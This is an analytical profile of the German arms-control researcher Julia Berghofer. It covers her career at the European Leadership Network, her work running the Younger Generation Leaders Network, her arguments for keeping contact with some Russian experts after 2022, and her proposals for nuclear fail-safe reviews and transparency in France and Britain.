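# Julia Berghofer: career, the Younger Generation Leaders Network, and views on nuclear risk

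## Education and career

Julia Berghofer is a German political scientist and Programme Lead for Nuclear Weapons and New Technologies at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a think tank and network of European political, military and diplomatic figures. She studies nuclear arms control and risk reduction in the Euro-Atlantic region (North America, Europe, Russia and the other post-Soviet states of Europe). According to her staff profile on the ELN website, she took over the work on new technologies only recently. Before that, she ran the ELN's work for the Younger Generation Leaders Network on Euro-Atlantic Security (YGLN), whose members are early-career professionals from Europe, Russia and North America. She has written one book alone, *Der neue Kalte Krieg* ("The New Cold War"), and edited another with YGLN colleagues. Both came out in 2023.

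### The ELN and its field

The European Leadership Network (ELN) turned ten in 2021. Its stated purpose is to help Europeans deal jointly with foreign, defence and security problems, and much of its work involves bringing together diplomats, retired officials and researchers. For example, its staff spent a week in New York in spring 2025, when governments were preparing the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They held one event with the Norwegian foreign ministry and another on artificial intelligence, and hosted a breakfast with the German Foreign Office at which the former US senator Sam Nunn spoke. They also met diplomats privately. *Strengthening the NPT* is the ELN's own account of the week. Outside funders pay for particular projects. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust funded the one whose findings Berghofer presented in New York, and the German Foreign Office supported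 the event on artificial intelligence.

*Staff Reflections* (Baldus and Branea, 2026), a collection of short essays by ELN staff, notes at the end that the ELN takes no formal policy positions. An ELN paper therefore represents only the views of the people who signed it, and only Berghofer's own writing and remarks show what Berghofer thinks.

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, and it need not aim at eliminating them, though people outside the field often treat it as a synonym for disarmament. For example, New START, the US–Russian treaty whose term ended in February 2026, capped the two largest arsenals but left both in place. In *Tried and tested* (2025), Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues called it the last remaining agreement to limit the size and deployment of nuclear arsenals. Their paper is about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never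 entered into force, though most governments act as if it had. That treaty bans every nuclear test explosion, however small, but does not stop a state from building new missiles, modernising its command systems or simulating warheads on a computer.

Nuclear disarmament means reducing arsenals with the goal of eliminating them. Risk reduction is more modest. Its practitioners assume the weapons will exist for some time and look for ways to make their use by accident, misjudgement or escalation less likely. For example, Ajudeonu and colleagues propose that China, Russia and the United States notify one another of the purpose and scope of their subcritical tests, which are experiments on nuclear material that stop short of a chain reaction, so that nobody misreads them. The European Leadership Network (ELN) has separate programmes for the two aims. *Nuclear and Multilateral Disarmament* works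 towards "sustainable and irreversible reductions", while *Nuclear deterrence and risk reduction* deals with crisis management and how people judge escalation under uncertainty. A government can want risk reduction without disarmament, and some campaigners for abolition distrust risk reduction because they think a safer arsenal is easier to keep.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the legal framework for most of these arguments. It bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and its Article VI commits the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to pursue disarmament. The treaty's third pillar, as Meier and Baldus (2026, *ELN reflections*) and others in the field call it, is cooperation on the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The parties hold a review conference every five years to assess how well they have all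 kept their commitments and to agree on priorities (Saar, *No Outcome, No Excuse*). The latest, in 2026, ended after four weeks without consensus on a text that Kimball (2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*) describes as very modest. It was the third review conference in a row to end without consensus.

### Studies and first jobs

Berghofer took her bachelor's degree in political and communication sciences at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and the University of Vienna. She then moved to Hamburg for a master's in political science, which she finished in 2016. Her thesis, according to an older biography from the European Leadership Network, was a scenario analysis of the future number of nuclear-weapon states. In scenario analysis, researchers set out several plausible futures and work out what would have to happen for each to occur. Her subject was close to the centre of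 the debate over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which exists largely to keep the number of nuclear-weapon states small. Besides the five powers the treaty recognises, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and whether others will follow depends on alliances and regional rivalries as much as on law.

As a student, Berghofer gained some experience in journalism, with the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and in Cape Town, according to *Julia Berghofer*, an author profile from the Heinrich Böll Foundation. She also worked at the Institute of Educational Sciences of the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Hamburg. She worked in the Berlin and Brussels offices of the Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, and for the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), a Hamburg research institute that studies Africa, Asia, Latin America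 and the Middle East. The order of these posts is uncertain.

Berghofer then worked as a project assistant in the organising team of the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of heads of government, ministers, generals and experts, until 2017. Until 2018 she was a research assistant at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, which advises the German parliament and government on foreign policy. She worked on nuclear disarmament and arms control at the SWP, which appears to have been her first research post in the field she has worked in since. At some point she was also the German coordinator of Parliamentarians for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament, an international network of legislators.

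### From policy fellow to programme lead

The YGLN invited Berghofer to join in 2017. In *Why junior networks matter*, an essay for the ELN's anniversary series, Berghofer (2021) wrote that this membership had led to her job at the ELN. She probably started in 2018, since she left the SWP that year and the ELN was introducing her as a policy fellow by 29 January 2019, in a notice of her article on cyber attacks against nuclear weapons systems (European Leadership Network, 2019, *Julia Berghofer on nuclear weapons and cyber risks for Heinrich Böll Foundation*).

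In August 2021 Berghofer was still a policy fellow, as well as the YGLN's coordinator and vice-chair. By 2023, when the European Leadership Network (ELN) ran an excerpt from her book, she was a senior policy fellow, a title she kept through most of 2025. At the spring meeting in New York that year, she presented findings on how states can respond to security threats and new technologies without relying more on nuclear weapons. In July the ELN gathered British parliamentarians to discuss the government's defence review, a new nuclear deal with France and the return of US nuclear weapons to Britain, and Berghofer gave the public debrief afterwards. In a Bluesky post about it on 25 July, the ELN called her "Senior Policy Fellow & YGLN Project Manager". On 8 October it advertised an event she was holding on the margins of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and called her only a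 senior policy fellow.

Baldus and Branea give her present title in their collection of 6 August 2026, so she was promoted at some point in the preceding ten months. The promotion seems to have been part of a wider reorganisation. In October 2025 the ELN listed three core programmes: multilateral arms control and non-proliferation, Russia–West relations, and emerging technologies and risk reduction. It now has a separate programme for risk reduction and deterrence, and Berghofer leads the one on nuclear weapons and technology. Nikita Gryazin, who coordinated the YGLN from 2020 to 2026 according to the European Leadership Network's *Nikita Gryazin*, is now a policy fellow in her programme. Both still sit on the YGLN's executive committee, according to the European Leadership Network's *YGLN Membership*.

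Her programme deals with how artificial intelligence, cyber operations and new data systems affect nuclear command, control and communications. These are the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies* sets out this remit under a slightly different programme name. She had already worked in this field, as the 2019 article on cyber attacks shows, but had not been responsible for all of it. Her colleague Rishi Paul presented the ELN's research on technology and nuclear decisions in New York in 2025.

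Her listed research interests have also changed. Her older ELN biography lists nuclear arms control, disarmament, West–Russia relations and NATO. The current one lists arms control and risk reduction, and no longer mentions disarmament. This may not mean much, since staff biographies follow job descriptions and get shorter as careers get longer. But the groups she has belonged to show the same shift, from language about abolishing nuclear weapons towards language about managing their danger.

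### Between ICAN and the French deterrent

Berghofer sat on the German board of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a worldwide coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants nuclear weapons outlawed and eliminated, until 2016. The campaign's two major successes came the year after she left, when states meeting at the United Nations adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons on 7 July 2017 and ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize later that year. Her time on the board also predates the campaign's next goal in Germany, which ICAN's *Eine feministische Kritik der Atombombe* (2019) states as getting the country to join the ban.

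In 2017/18, shortly after her time at ICAN, she spent a year in a French programme called Réseau nucléaire et stratégie – nouvelle génération (RNS-NG), roughly "nuclear and strategy network – new generation". Its participants deal only with strategic nuclear questions. Most are French, and a few come from the NATO countries that take part in nuclear sharing, under which allies such as Germany host American nuclear bombs and keep aircraft ready to deliver them. The organisers expect participants to have a sound grasp of deterrence, the doctrine that the threat of nuclear retaliation keeps an adversary from attacking. People who accept this doctrine ask how to keep the threat believable, whereas ICAN's campaigners want all such threats withdrawn, including France's.

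In her 2021 essay, Berghofer recalled wondering whether her French colleagues would take her presence for "a silent act of infiltration". She wrote that they did not, or at least never told her if they did, and that the group made her welcome. She also described a bus ride to CESTA, a research centre of the French nuclear weapons programme, during which the participants argued about how the German position on nuclear matters comes across in France.

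The bus was taking an ICAN alumna to CESTA, which houses part of the simulation programme meant to keep the French deterrent working over the long term. France has ratified the test-ban treaty, one of the disarmament movement's most valued promises, and so has given up checking its warheads by exploding them. Ajudeonu and colleagues note that the treaty still allows simulations, which together with subcritical tests give established nuclear powers enough assurance about their warheads to keep their arsenals.

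It is unclear how far the year changed Berghofer's mind. In a 2021 essay praising young professionals' networks, one of which she was coordinating, she wrote that her thinking on nuclear matters had been "very one-sided" before she began working with American and Russian colleagues. The admission was frank, but she did not say which opinions she had dropped, and she credited the Americans and Russians for the change, not the French.

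Five years later, in her contribution to the August 2026 collection, Berghofer described visits to two museums. The one in Hiroshima had shown her that to an ordinary citizen a nuclear weapon is "nothing more than an instrument of terror". The one in Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs, struck her as blatantly uncritical, and she was humbled by how completely people in arms control are cut off from those who see the bomb that way. The piece does not suggest that she had come to support deterrence. She probably kept much of the moral judgement that goes with ICAN but came to think it was no reason to avoid the other side.

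Berghofer also belongs to the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, in which former and serving officials and experts from North America, Europe and Russia develop joint proposals for making military confrontation less dangerous. She is also a member of the Böll Foundation's Forum Neue Sicherheitspolitik ("forum for new security policy"), a German group for emerging specialists. She has written that the forum chooses its members along party lines and that most of them are women. Party politics and the representation of women are also subjects of her writing outside nuclear weapons. Her author page at AGI, an American institute for German affairs, lists an article on the Greens' prospects before the 2021 German election and another on the share of women in European parliaments.

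## Running the Younger Generation Leaders Network and keeping contact with Russian experts

The network that led Berghofer to her job began as a response to the crisis in Ukraine. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, launched a Younger Generation Task Force on Ukraine and Euro-Atlantic Security. NTI thought mistrust between Russia and the West was the main obstacle to security in the region. It hoped that people in their twenties and thirties who met regularly would learn to talk to one another and avoid their elders' mistakes. NTI's *Younger Generation Leaders Network Marks 3rd Anniversary in Minsk* lists the network's other founders as the ELN, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a think tank in Washington) and the Russian International Affairs Council (a think tank in Moscow). The founders wanted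 to bring young Ukrainians and Russians together, along with other Europeans and Americans.

The task force first met in Sofia in October 2014 and talked only about Ukraine. In Riga the following April, members widened the discussion to Euro-Atlantic security as a whole and decided to form four working groups. They also reviewed how well "track 2" diplomacy works. This means unofficial talks among experts and former officials, which is roughly what the network does. That summer the task force merged with a Carnegie network for young professionals, and in September 2015 the combined group met in Sarajevo under its present name, according to the European Leadership Network's *8th YGLN Meeting*.

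The members were meant to run the network themselves eventually. In Sarajevo they agreed that the co-chairs of the working groups would form a core group to steer it alongside the sponsors, and in Minsk in September 2017 they adopted a plan to become self-governing during 2018. It is unclear how far they got, but the network became part of the ELN, and by 2021 Berghofer was coordinating it from there. The Open Nuclear Network's *Three ONN Team Members Join Younger Generation Leaders Network* described it as an ELN initiative in 2023, and the European Leadership Network's *Our Network Structure* lists it as one of four core networks.

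The two organisations had been close from the start. The European Leadership Network's *Sponsors*, an older list of backers, lists the former British defence secretary Des Browne as both vice-chair of NTI and chair of the ELN. Thomas Frear, once an ELN research fellow, sat on a "governing troika" that helped run the YGLN, according to the ELN's *Thomas Frear*.

### Members and management

The Nuclear Threat Initiative at first counted 60 members from 24 countries in the network, and later, in *The YGLN*, 80 from 27. The European Leadership Network reported more than 100 members by 2024, and its *Younger Generation Leaders Network on Euro-Atlantic Security (YGLN)* now gives 150, of more than 35 nationalities. So the network kept growing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and it took in a new cohort as early as January 2023. Its members work in security policy,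 economics, journalism, law and civil society.

The membership list published by the European Leadership Network includes serving officials from the US State and Defense Departments, the German Foreign Office and the French armed forces ministry, as well as an adviser to the president of Finland. Several members work in Ukraine. No member on the list has an employer in Russia, but some of the independent researchers could live there, and some people may have good reason to stay off a public list.

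An eight-member executive committee runs the network. Besides Berghofer, it includes Yehor Brailian, an analyst at the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, and Alisiya Ivanova of the Minsk Dialogue Council, a Belarusian think tank. Gryazin, the former coordinator, now oversees the network as an adviser, according to the European Leadership Network. It is unclear who, if anyone, has taken over the daily work.

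### Berghofer's part

Berghofer's first meeting was in Warsaw, presumably the April 2017 gathering, where 56 participants discussed subjects including populism, NATO–Russia relations and strategic stability. She later wrote that a former British defence minister had selected her; this was almost certainly Browne. She was flattered but worried about whether she was good enough to join some 80 very well-educated people, a worry that went away over drinks in the city centre.

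Gryazin's years as coordinator overlap with hers, so they probably shared the work, with Berghofer as project manager. The European Leadership Network still listed her as vice-chair in spring 2024.

Much of the work was introducing members to people they would not otherwise have met. In Minsk, they asked representatives of non-governmental organisations how they kept up human rights work in a repressive country. They also heard from the Belarusian deputy foreign minister and leaders of parliament. In Warsaw they met Marek Belka, a former prime minister of Poland, and in Berlin they met Angela Merkel's closest military adviser at the Chancellor's Office.

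The Moscow meeting, in November 2019, was the network's first in Russia. About 20 members came, and the Russian International Affairs Council co-hosted it. They discussed disinformation and the hostile stories that Russian and Western media tell about each other, and concluded that more travel between Russia, the rest of Europe and the United States might help young people vary their sources of news. The European Leadership Network's *11th YGLN Meeting* lists participants from Armenia, Azerbaijan, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Apparently no Ukrainians attended, although the network was created to bring Ukrainians and Russians together and the full-scale invasion was still more than two years away.

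In her 2021 essay, Berghofer accepted that such groups are very exclusive, since they expect ambition, a first-rate education and excellent communication skills, but she wanted more diversity within those limits. The YGLN had committed to gender balance, which it reached in 2021, and to recruiting more people from racial, ethnic and religious minorities. In its latest round, it had gathered suggestions from networks that support Black people and people of colour in international security. She thought junior networks could change faster than senior ones, because most leaders in the region are white and male.

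She valued diversity partly for reasons of fairness, but she also thought it made the debates better. She argued that a group with more women and minorities gets a more realistic picture of the world, and that problems on which older approaches have failed, such as climate change, need new thinking. She gave no example of a YGLN discussion that went differently because of who took part. Her best evidence concerns nationality. She wrote that hearing people from across the region talk about the "frozen conflicts" of Eastern Europe, territorial disputes in which fighting has largely stopped without a settlement, had changed how she judged things, and that she had become eager to listen to views that differed from her own.

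### The case for keeping contact

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made that kind of listening much harder to defend. In *Der neue Kalte Krieg* (2023), which is mostly about the nuclear and hybrid threats from Russia, Berghofer argued that Western experts should still keep talking to some of their Russian colleagues. The ELN published the passage in English.

Berghofer's main claim is that refusing all contact is too simple, and that organisers have to decide case by case with whom an open and constructive exchange is still possible. There may be few such people, but they can show outsiders how one part of Russian society thinks. The West blames these Russians for not overthrowing the regime, and they are strangers in their own country, which largely supports the war.

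Many of her colleagues use a simpler test and talk only to Russians who have left the country. Berghofer finds this understandable but thinks where Russians live is an unreliable guide to their opinions. Some left because they feared military service or other reprisals, not mainly because they opposed the Kremlin. Some who condemn the war have stayed because they do not want to leave their parents or doubt they could earn a living abroad with an unpopular passport.

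She also thinks Russian specialists are useful on nuclear matters. Russian nuclear doctrine has to be interpreted as well as translated, which is hard for Western experts who cannot follow the debate in the Russian media. A Russian who knows both sides can explain what a phrase means in context and correct false accounts of NATO in Russia. Berghofer writes that the Kremlin and platforms close to it, such as the Valdai Club, a prominent Russian discussion forum, regularly take remarks by American and NATO representatives out of context to make the Russian public fear a Western attack.

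The case for having someone interpret Russian doctrine is stronger than the case for requiring that person to be a Russian living in Russia, since émigrés and the many Ukrainian experts who read Russian can also do it. A colleague in Moscow might add a sense of which arguments are current among people near the government, which is useful if the colleague is free to share it. Russians acting as fact-checkers would have to correct the Kremlin's account of NATO in public for it to work, and that would draw the attention from the authorities that Berghofer wants to spare participants.

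Her last argument is that somebody will have to rebuild relations after the war. She asked young Ukrainians and Russians she had worked with why they had stayed in touch, and the English excerpt reproduces two of the five answers, without names. A Russian expert says that the seeds of future cooperation should be sown now, because one day there must be people who trust each other. A Ukrainian expert points to France and Germany, which made peace after three wars in about eighty years.

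These two answers do not quite support the same policy. The Ukrainian describes a just and lasting peace as the basis for reconciliation, which seems to put peace first. Someone could agree with that entire answer and still see no reason to meet Russians during the war. The Franco-German comparison is also limited, because that reconciliation followed Germany's total defeat and occupation.

### The case against

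Berghofer paraphrases her critics' objections without naming them. Some colleagues told her it was unlikely that even one Ukrainian would agree to talk to Russian experts. Others said the Russians would only repeat Kremlin propaganda. The case against her is stronger than these two objections.

Someone who lives in Russia, keeps a job there and travels to meet Western officials probably does so with the authorities' tolerance. That limits what the person can say, and the authorities may want a report afterwards. A network whose members include serving American, German and French officials is an attractive place to gather information or test which arguments are well received. The network's institutional links deserve the same suspicion. In the older list of sponsors, Ivan Timofeev appears as a representative of the Russian International Affairs Council who also headed a programme at the Valdai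 Club. Berghofer accuses that forum of distorting what NATO representatives say. It is unclear whether the council still supports the network.

The burdens also fall unevenly. Ukrainians who attend may face criticism at home and have to sit with citizens of the country that is bombing theirs, but if they decline, the Russians' account of the war goes unanswered. Russians who speak frankly risk reprisals, while the organisers can return safely to Berlin or London.

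A Ukrainian critic could go further and reject NTI's premise for the network, that the main problem is a lack of trust between Russia and the West. If the main problem is instead that Russia invaded its neighbour, bringing both sides together as equals makes an attack look like a misunderstanding. Ukrainians already had good reason to distrust Russia in 2014, and later events confirmed their distrust.

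Berghofer concedes much of this. She says that the fear of propaganda has some basis, that some Russian experts became shockingly more radical when the war began, and that others seek out Westerners to win them over. She accepts that contact can harm Ukrainians' reputations and peace of mind, and that it can draw the authorities' attention to Russians, with unforeseeable consequences. She also admits that some nuclear meetings achieve little, and quotes a Western colleague: "We don't know what to talk about with the Russian participants".

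Berghofer also describes what she calls the grey zone, experts who seem to belong more or less to the Russian system and whose motives nobody can establish. They may want to collect information, spread falsehoods or undermine the system from within. Some are surprisingly critical of Putin in private but would never condemn the invasion in front of a group. She says it is hard to judge whether talking to them is still worthwhile.

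The weak point of deciding case by case is that an informer who wants to win trust would behave like a frightened dissident, criticising Putin in private and keeping quiet in company. Berghofer offers no way to tell them apart, and there may not be one.

Berghofer wants organisers to choose venues carefully and severely restrict the use of social media. Participants should understand that they may not share the results of a discussion, or may share them only anonymously. These rules protect people from outsiders, such as a hostile journalist or an official looking through conference photographs, but not from a participant who reports to the Russian authorities. Organisers can reduce that risk by inviting people they have known for years and by assuming that anything said in the room may reach Moscow.

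Some Ukrainians do take part, as Berghofer points out in response to the claim that none would. She recalls a forest walk with Ukrainian scientists who had at first refused to talk to their Russian counterparts, during which they discussed a famous walk that Ronald Reagan took with Mikhail Gorbachev. She does not make clear whether any Russians joined them. Later meetings are better evidence. The YGLN's annual gathering in Vienna in November 2024 brought together 35 people, including some from Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. Members from Ukraine and Russia were also in New York for the NPT meeting in spring 2025, according to the European Leadership Network.

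Some Ukrainians are willing, but that does not answer the objection about equal seats, which the excerpt does not address. Berghofer calls the Kremlin regime criminal and does not treat the two countries as equally to blame. She could have replied that a meeting need not be neutral about who started the war. Her argument works best for small, private meetings among people who already know one another, where Ukrainians can stay away without losing their place in the network. It is much weaker for people in the grey zone.

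### What would show that such dialogue works

Nearly all of Berghofer's evidence comes from her own observation. She describes Russians who showed deep sympathy for Ukrainian colleagues, and says she has attended nuclear meetings where Russians made useful contributions. There is no reason to doubt her, but she was running the network, and she asked for statements from people who had kept in touch. Those who had broken off contact might have given very different answers.

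The ELN's own accounts do not fill the gap. In 2024 it ran a six-month mentoring programme for 25 people from the YGLN and from a newer network for young Europeans. The evidence of success in the ELN's *Impact case study* consists of appreciative quotations from mentors and participants, one of whom mentions that two people found good jobs. That may be enough for a mentoring scheme, but it would not justify asking Ukrainians and Russians to take personal risks.

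Organisers could get better evidence by surveying members before they join and again some years later, and comparing them with similar applicants who did not get a place. To test whether Russian participants help others understand the Kremlin, researchers could ask Western experts to forecast Russian nuclear statements or decisions, and check whether those who attend the meetings are more accurate than those who only read Russian sources. Officials could say whether an idea from a meeting had reached them and changed a decision.

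Public statements are a poor substitute for contact with Russian experts. YGLN members once published an open letter urging Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin to preserve the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Russian missiles, and to extend New START. The missile treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START was extended in 2021, after Trump had left office. The letter shows that members could agree on a text, but not that either president noticed it.

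A fair assessment would also count the harm, including how many Russians the authorities questioned after a meeting and how many Ukrainians left the network because it included Russians. Only the organisers could collect those figures, and the anonymity that protects participants would make them hard for anyone else to check.

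## Positions on nuclear weapons and arms control

In 2021, Berghofer said her thinking on nuclear issues had once been "very one-sided", referring mainly to whom she had been listening to. She said this right after discussing frozen conflicts, as another example of why she now seeks out views that differ from her own. The remark is weak evidence that she changed her mind about deterrence or abolition.

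Since then she has mostly called for steps governments could take while they still have nuclear weapons, which exposes her to criticism from two sides. Some critics think Europe needs more nuclear deterrence because Russia is threatening and American protection has become doubtful. Others want to outlaw the weapons now and point to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 2017 ban that ICAN campaigned for and that no nuclear-armed state has joined.

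### The new Cold War

The hybrid threats in *Der neue Kalte Krieg* are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. The book's German blurb mentions nuclear escalation, the destruction of important infrastructure and disinformation campaigns. According to the blurb, Germany and the EU know about the danger but lack suitable strategies for defending themselves. The European Leadership Network says Berghofer discusses how Western states can prepare for a long confrontation with Russia.

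In the passage the ELN translated, she also complains about a lack of expertise. She writes that until recently Western capitals gave little attention to deterrence, the defence of NATO territory or strategic stability (roughly, a situation in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first). She finds this understandable after the Cold War, but thinks it left many countries short of people who know the subject. She is a former ICAN board member, and wanting more expertise on deterrence does not necessarily mean she believes in it.

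Advocates of a European bomb would say that experts and well-guarded infrastructure do not protect against nuclear blackmail. Thorsten Benner, director of the Berlin think tank GPPi, took this view in a debate that GPPi published as *Do We Need the Bomb* (2025). He would prefer a world without nuclear weapons but thinks nobody is currently willing to disarm, so Europe must invest in a shared deterrent that does not depend on the United States. His opponent, the Social Democratic politician Ralf Stegner, answered that Europe was not defenceless, because Finland and Sweden had joined NATO and Putin had still not achieved his aims in Ukraine.

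Supporters of prohibition worry instead that talk of a new Cold War makes rearmament seem natural. Jana Baldus, Berghofer's colleague at the European Leadership Network, makes a related point in the network's collection of commentaries, *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026). She thinks debates about independent European deterrents signal that nuclear weapons are valuable, which could weaken the case against other countries acquiring them.

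### Security without more reliance on nuclear weapons

Berghofer addressed Benner's question in spring 2025, in a New York talk on how states can respond to threats without relying more on nuclear weapons. She spoke on the opening day of the NPT preparatory meeting, at an event about the "salience" of nuclear weapons, meaning how large a part they play in a state's security policy. The European Leadership Network's account of the event gives the subject of her talk but not her findings.

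*Turning down the heat*, a European Leadership Network policy brief on the same theme that Berghofer did not write, gives some idea of the measures under discussion. It calls for states with and without nuclear weapons to talk regularly about what each finds threatening and to treat nuclear threats as inadmissible. It also covers negative security assurances, promises by nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

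These measures would do little for a government that fears a Russian attack and no longer trusts Washington. In a brief published that June, the European Policy Centre (2025), a think tank, argued that deterrence without a nuclear dimension is incomplete and may not work against a nuclear-armed adversary. It cited Russia's new intermediate-range missiles and mixed American signals about NATO. Promises of restraint have also become harder to believe because Russia has threatened Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances.

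However, the nuclear guarantee may be the last part of American protection that Europe loses. The ICDS (2025), an Estonian think tank, described an idea popular among Republicans in which Europeans take over most of their conventional defence while the United States continues to provide nuclear deterrence. If that happens, Europe's most urgent shortages will be in conventional forces, and the aim of Berghofer's project looks more realistic. If the United States withdraws the nuclear guarantee too, the meaning of "without increasing reliance" becomes unclear, since a country that replaces American nuclear protection with French relies on nuclear weapons about as much as before.

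Many states without nuclear weapons, especially in the global South, think reliance on them is already too high. According to Baldus, they argue that deterrence breaks at least the spirit of the NPT's disarmament commitments and always carries a risk of nuclear war. The ELN's account includes no reply from Berghofer to either side.

### Fail-safe reviews

Her most detailed proposal is for nuclear-armed states to review their own safeguards regularly and say more about them in public. She made it on 2 October 2025 in a policy brief on "fail-safe" measures, which guard against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) explains that the term comes from engineering and that one of its first known uses in nuclear operations was in a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. The Air Force wanted to be able to launch its bombers on warning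 without committing them to an attack, so crews would continue to their targets only if they received a specific order. If the radio broke down and no order came, they would turn back.

Modern fail-safe measures cover the whole command system, including computers, buildings and staff. A fail-safe review is a check on whether they still work. The two American reviews, the only comprehensive ones known to have taken place in any country, show roughly how it is done:

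1. The legislature orders a review. According to Berghofer, Congress mandated both.
2. The government appoints reviewers who have access to secret material but do not belong to the nuclear establishment, so that nobody is marking their own work.
3. The reviewers look for ways the system could fail. The first panel, which worked from 1990 to 1992, had to check that nobody could use a weapon without authority and that an authorised order would still be carried out promptly and reliably.
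4. They recommend improvements, and legislators receive a secret briefing, as Congress did in the 1990s.
5. The government decides what to change. In the late 1990s the US Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines, the one concrete result of the first review that Berghofer identifies.
6. After some years the process starts again, because the threats have changed. The law requiring the second review cited new dangers from cyber operations, space and information warfare.

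In the third step, reviewers cannot simply recommend as many locks as possible, because a lock that stops a rogue officer may also delay a lawful order. But a force that can launch very quickly leaves less time to discover that a warning was false.

The second review ended shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. When Berghofer wrote her brief, his administration had not commented publicly on the findings, and she assumed that Congress had not yet heard them. The only public evidence that reviews work is therefore one improvement, made several years after the panel that recommended it finished its work. There may be other, secret improvements, but outsiders cannot count them as evidence.

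The main attraction of a fail-safe review is that a government can do it alone, without a treaty partner or foreign inspectors. The review makes that government's weapons safer even if Russia and China do nothing. Berghofer admits that the two countries might not respond to Western openness.

Some advocates would go much further. In the Arms Control Association's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024), Steven Andreasen includes a no-first-use pledge and limits on the president's sole authority to order nuclear use among possible American safeguards. Berghofer does not propose changing doctrine. She tells the French and British governments that they can take up the subject without changing their deterrence language or capabilities, which makes her proposal easier for them to accept but less useful to anyone who wants a change of policy.

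#### France and Britain

Berghofer concentrates on France and Britain because it is uncertain whether Washington will engage. She regards France as a good example. Its defence code has a section on government control of the deterrent (*Contrôle gouvernemental*), which separates the people who would carry out a nuclear order from those responsible for security. A special gendarmerie unit protects the weapons, and parliament receives reports. The last substantial update, in 2024, dealt with new threats to information systems. French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" because they consider their arrangements specific to France. Berghofer wanted them to explain these arrangements in a paper for the 2026 NPT review conference.

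Britain has no comparable document. Berghofer found only one recent discussion of the matter in Parliament, in March 2023, when Lord Browne asked whether the government planned a review like the American one. Browne, who has chaired the ELN, was already campaigning for such reviews, so his question is weak evidence of wider interest in Parliament. Berghofer wants the Ministry of Defence to say more about the bodies that check the British system. One of them, the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group, apparently looks for weaknesses across the whole deterrent, but hardly anything about it is public.

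She also suggests that the two countries write a joint paper, and that Britain raise the subject with the other recognised nuclear powers while it chairs their forum, the P5. The five states could start with a glossary, because "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, and then exchange the basic principles of their safeguards.

Berghofer's recommendations focus more on openness than on reviews. She writes that French and British safeguards are considered reliable and robust, but that little is known about most countries' measures or how often they update them. If so, an independent review in London would be more useful than a paper describing existing committees. She says political oversight would "undoubtedly" lead to stricter safety measures, which is plausible, but she gives no evidence.

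#### What other states can do

States without nuclear weapons cannot order nuclear powers to review their safeguards, but they can make the subject awkward to avoid. Berghofer suggests that they hold their own events on it at NPT meetings, include it in their working papers and ask the P5 to put it on their agenda. In May 2025, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Germany and Sweden, called on nuclear powers to review their safeguards regularly.

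NATO members could also ask the United States, Britain and France for classified briefings, either among governments or in the alliance's Parliamentary Assembly. Berghofer thinks these would be easier to arrange than a discussion in the NPT, because adversaries would not be listening. Germany has already lent some support by hosting the 2025 breakfast in New York with the ELN, which was about transparency on safeguards. Deborah Rosenblum, a former senior Pentagon official responsible for nuclear programmes, spoke there alongside Nunn.

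Berghofer's brief is part of a campaign that several organisations have run since 2020. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists an appeal by Browne, Nunn, the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov and others for reviews in all nuclear-armed states. The ELN and its Asian counterpart, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, have organised workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, according to the ELN's *From Risk to Reduction*. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists a 2026 joint statement co-written by the Grandview Institution, a think tank in Beijing. This shows some interest among Chinese experts, though no government has promised a review as a result.

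#### Objections

Supporters of stronger deterrence could object that publicity helps an enemy look for weak points. Berghofer answers with the example of France, whose government describes who is responsible for what without revealing secrets. This is a good but partial answer, because outsiders can't judge from an organisation chart whether the safeguards work, and governments have the most reason to hide the details that would let them judge.

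Some non-nuclear states, including several in the global South, fear that nuclear powers will offer risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament. Berghofer concedes that this fear is "not unfounded", but argues that nuclear powers should still have to explain how they keep their arsenals safe, and that risk reduction and disarmament complement each other.

Openness about nuclear safeguards is compatible with disarmament in principle, but critics fear what governments will do in practice, and part of Berghofer's own brief supports that fear. Britain's 2025 defence review announced a "National Endeavour", a public campaign to explain why the country needs its deterrent, while Britain is bringing back air-launched nuclear weapons. Berghofer suggests using information about safeguards in that campaign, and writes that openness would strengthen the legitimacy of the British and French nuclear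 postures. She may have chosen these arguments because they appeal to officials in London and Paris, but a campaigner for prohibition would see them as a way of making the public comfortable with weapons it ought to reject.

### Nuclear testing

Trump's comments on Truth Social started a debate about resuming nuclear tests. Berghofer responded on 20 November 2025 with "Nuclear testing: Unwise, unnecessary, and unwelcome", which defended the halt to testing, one of the few restraints that nearly all nuclear powers still observed. The European Leadership Network reprinted it in its May 2026 collection.

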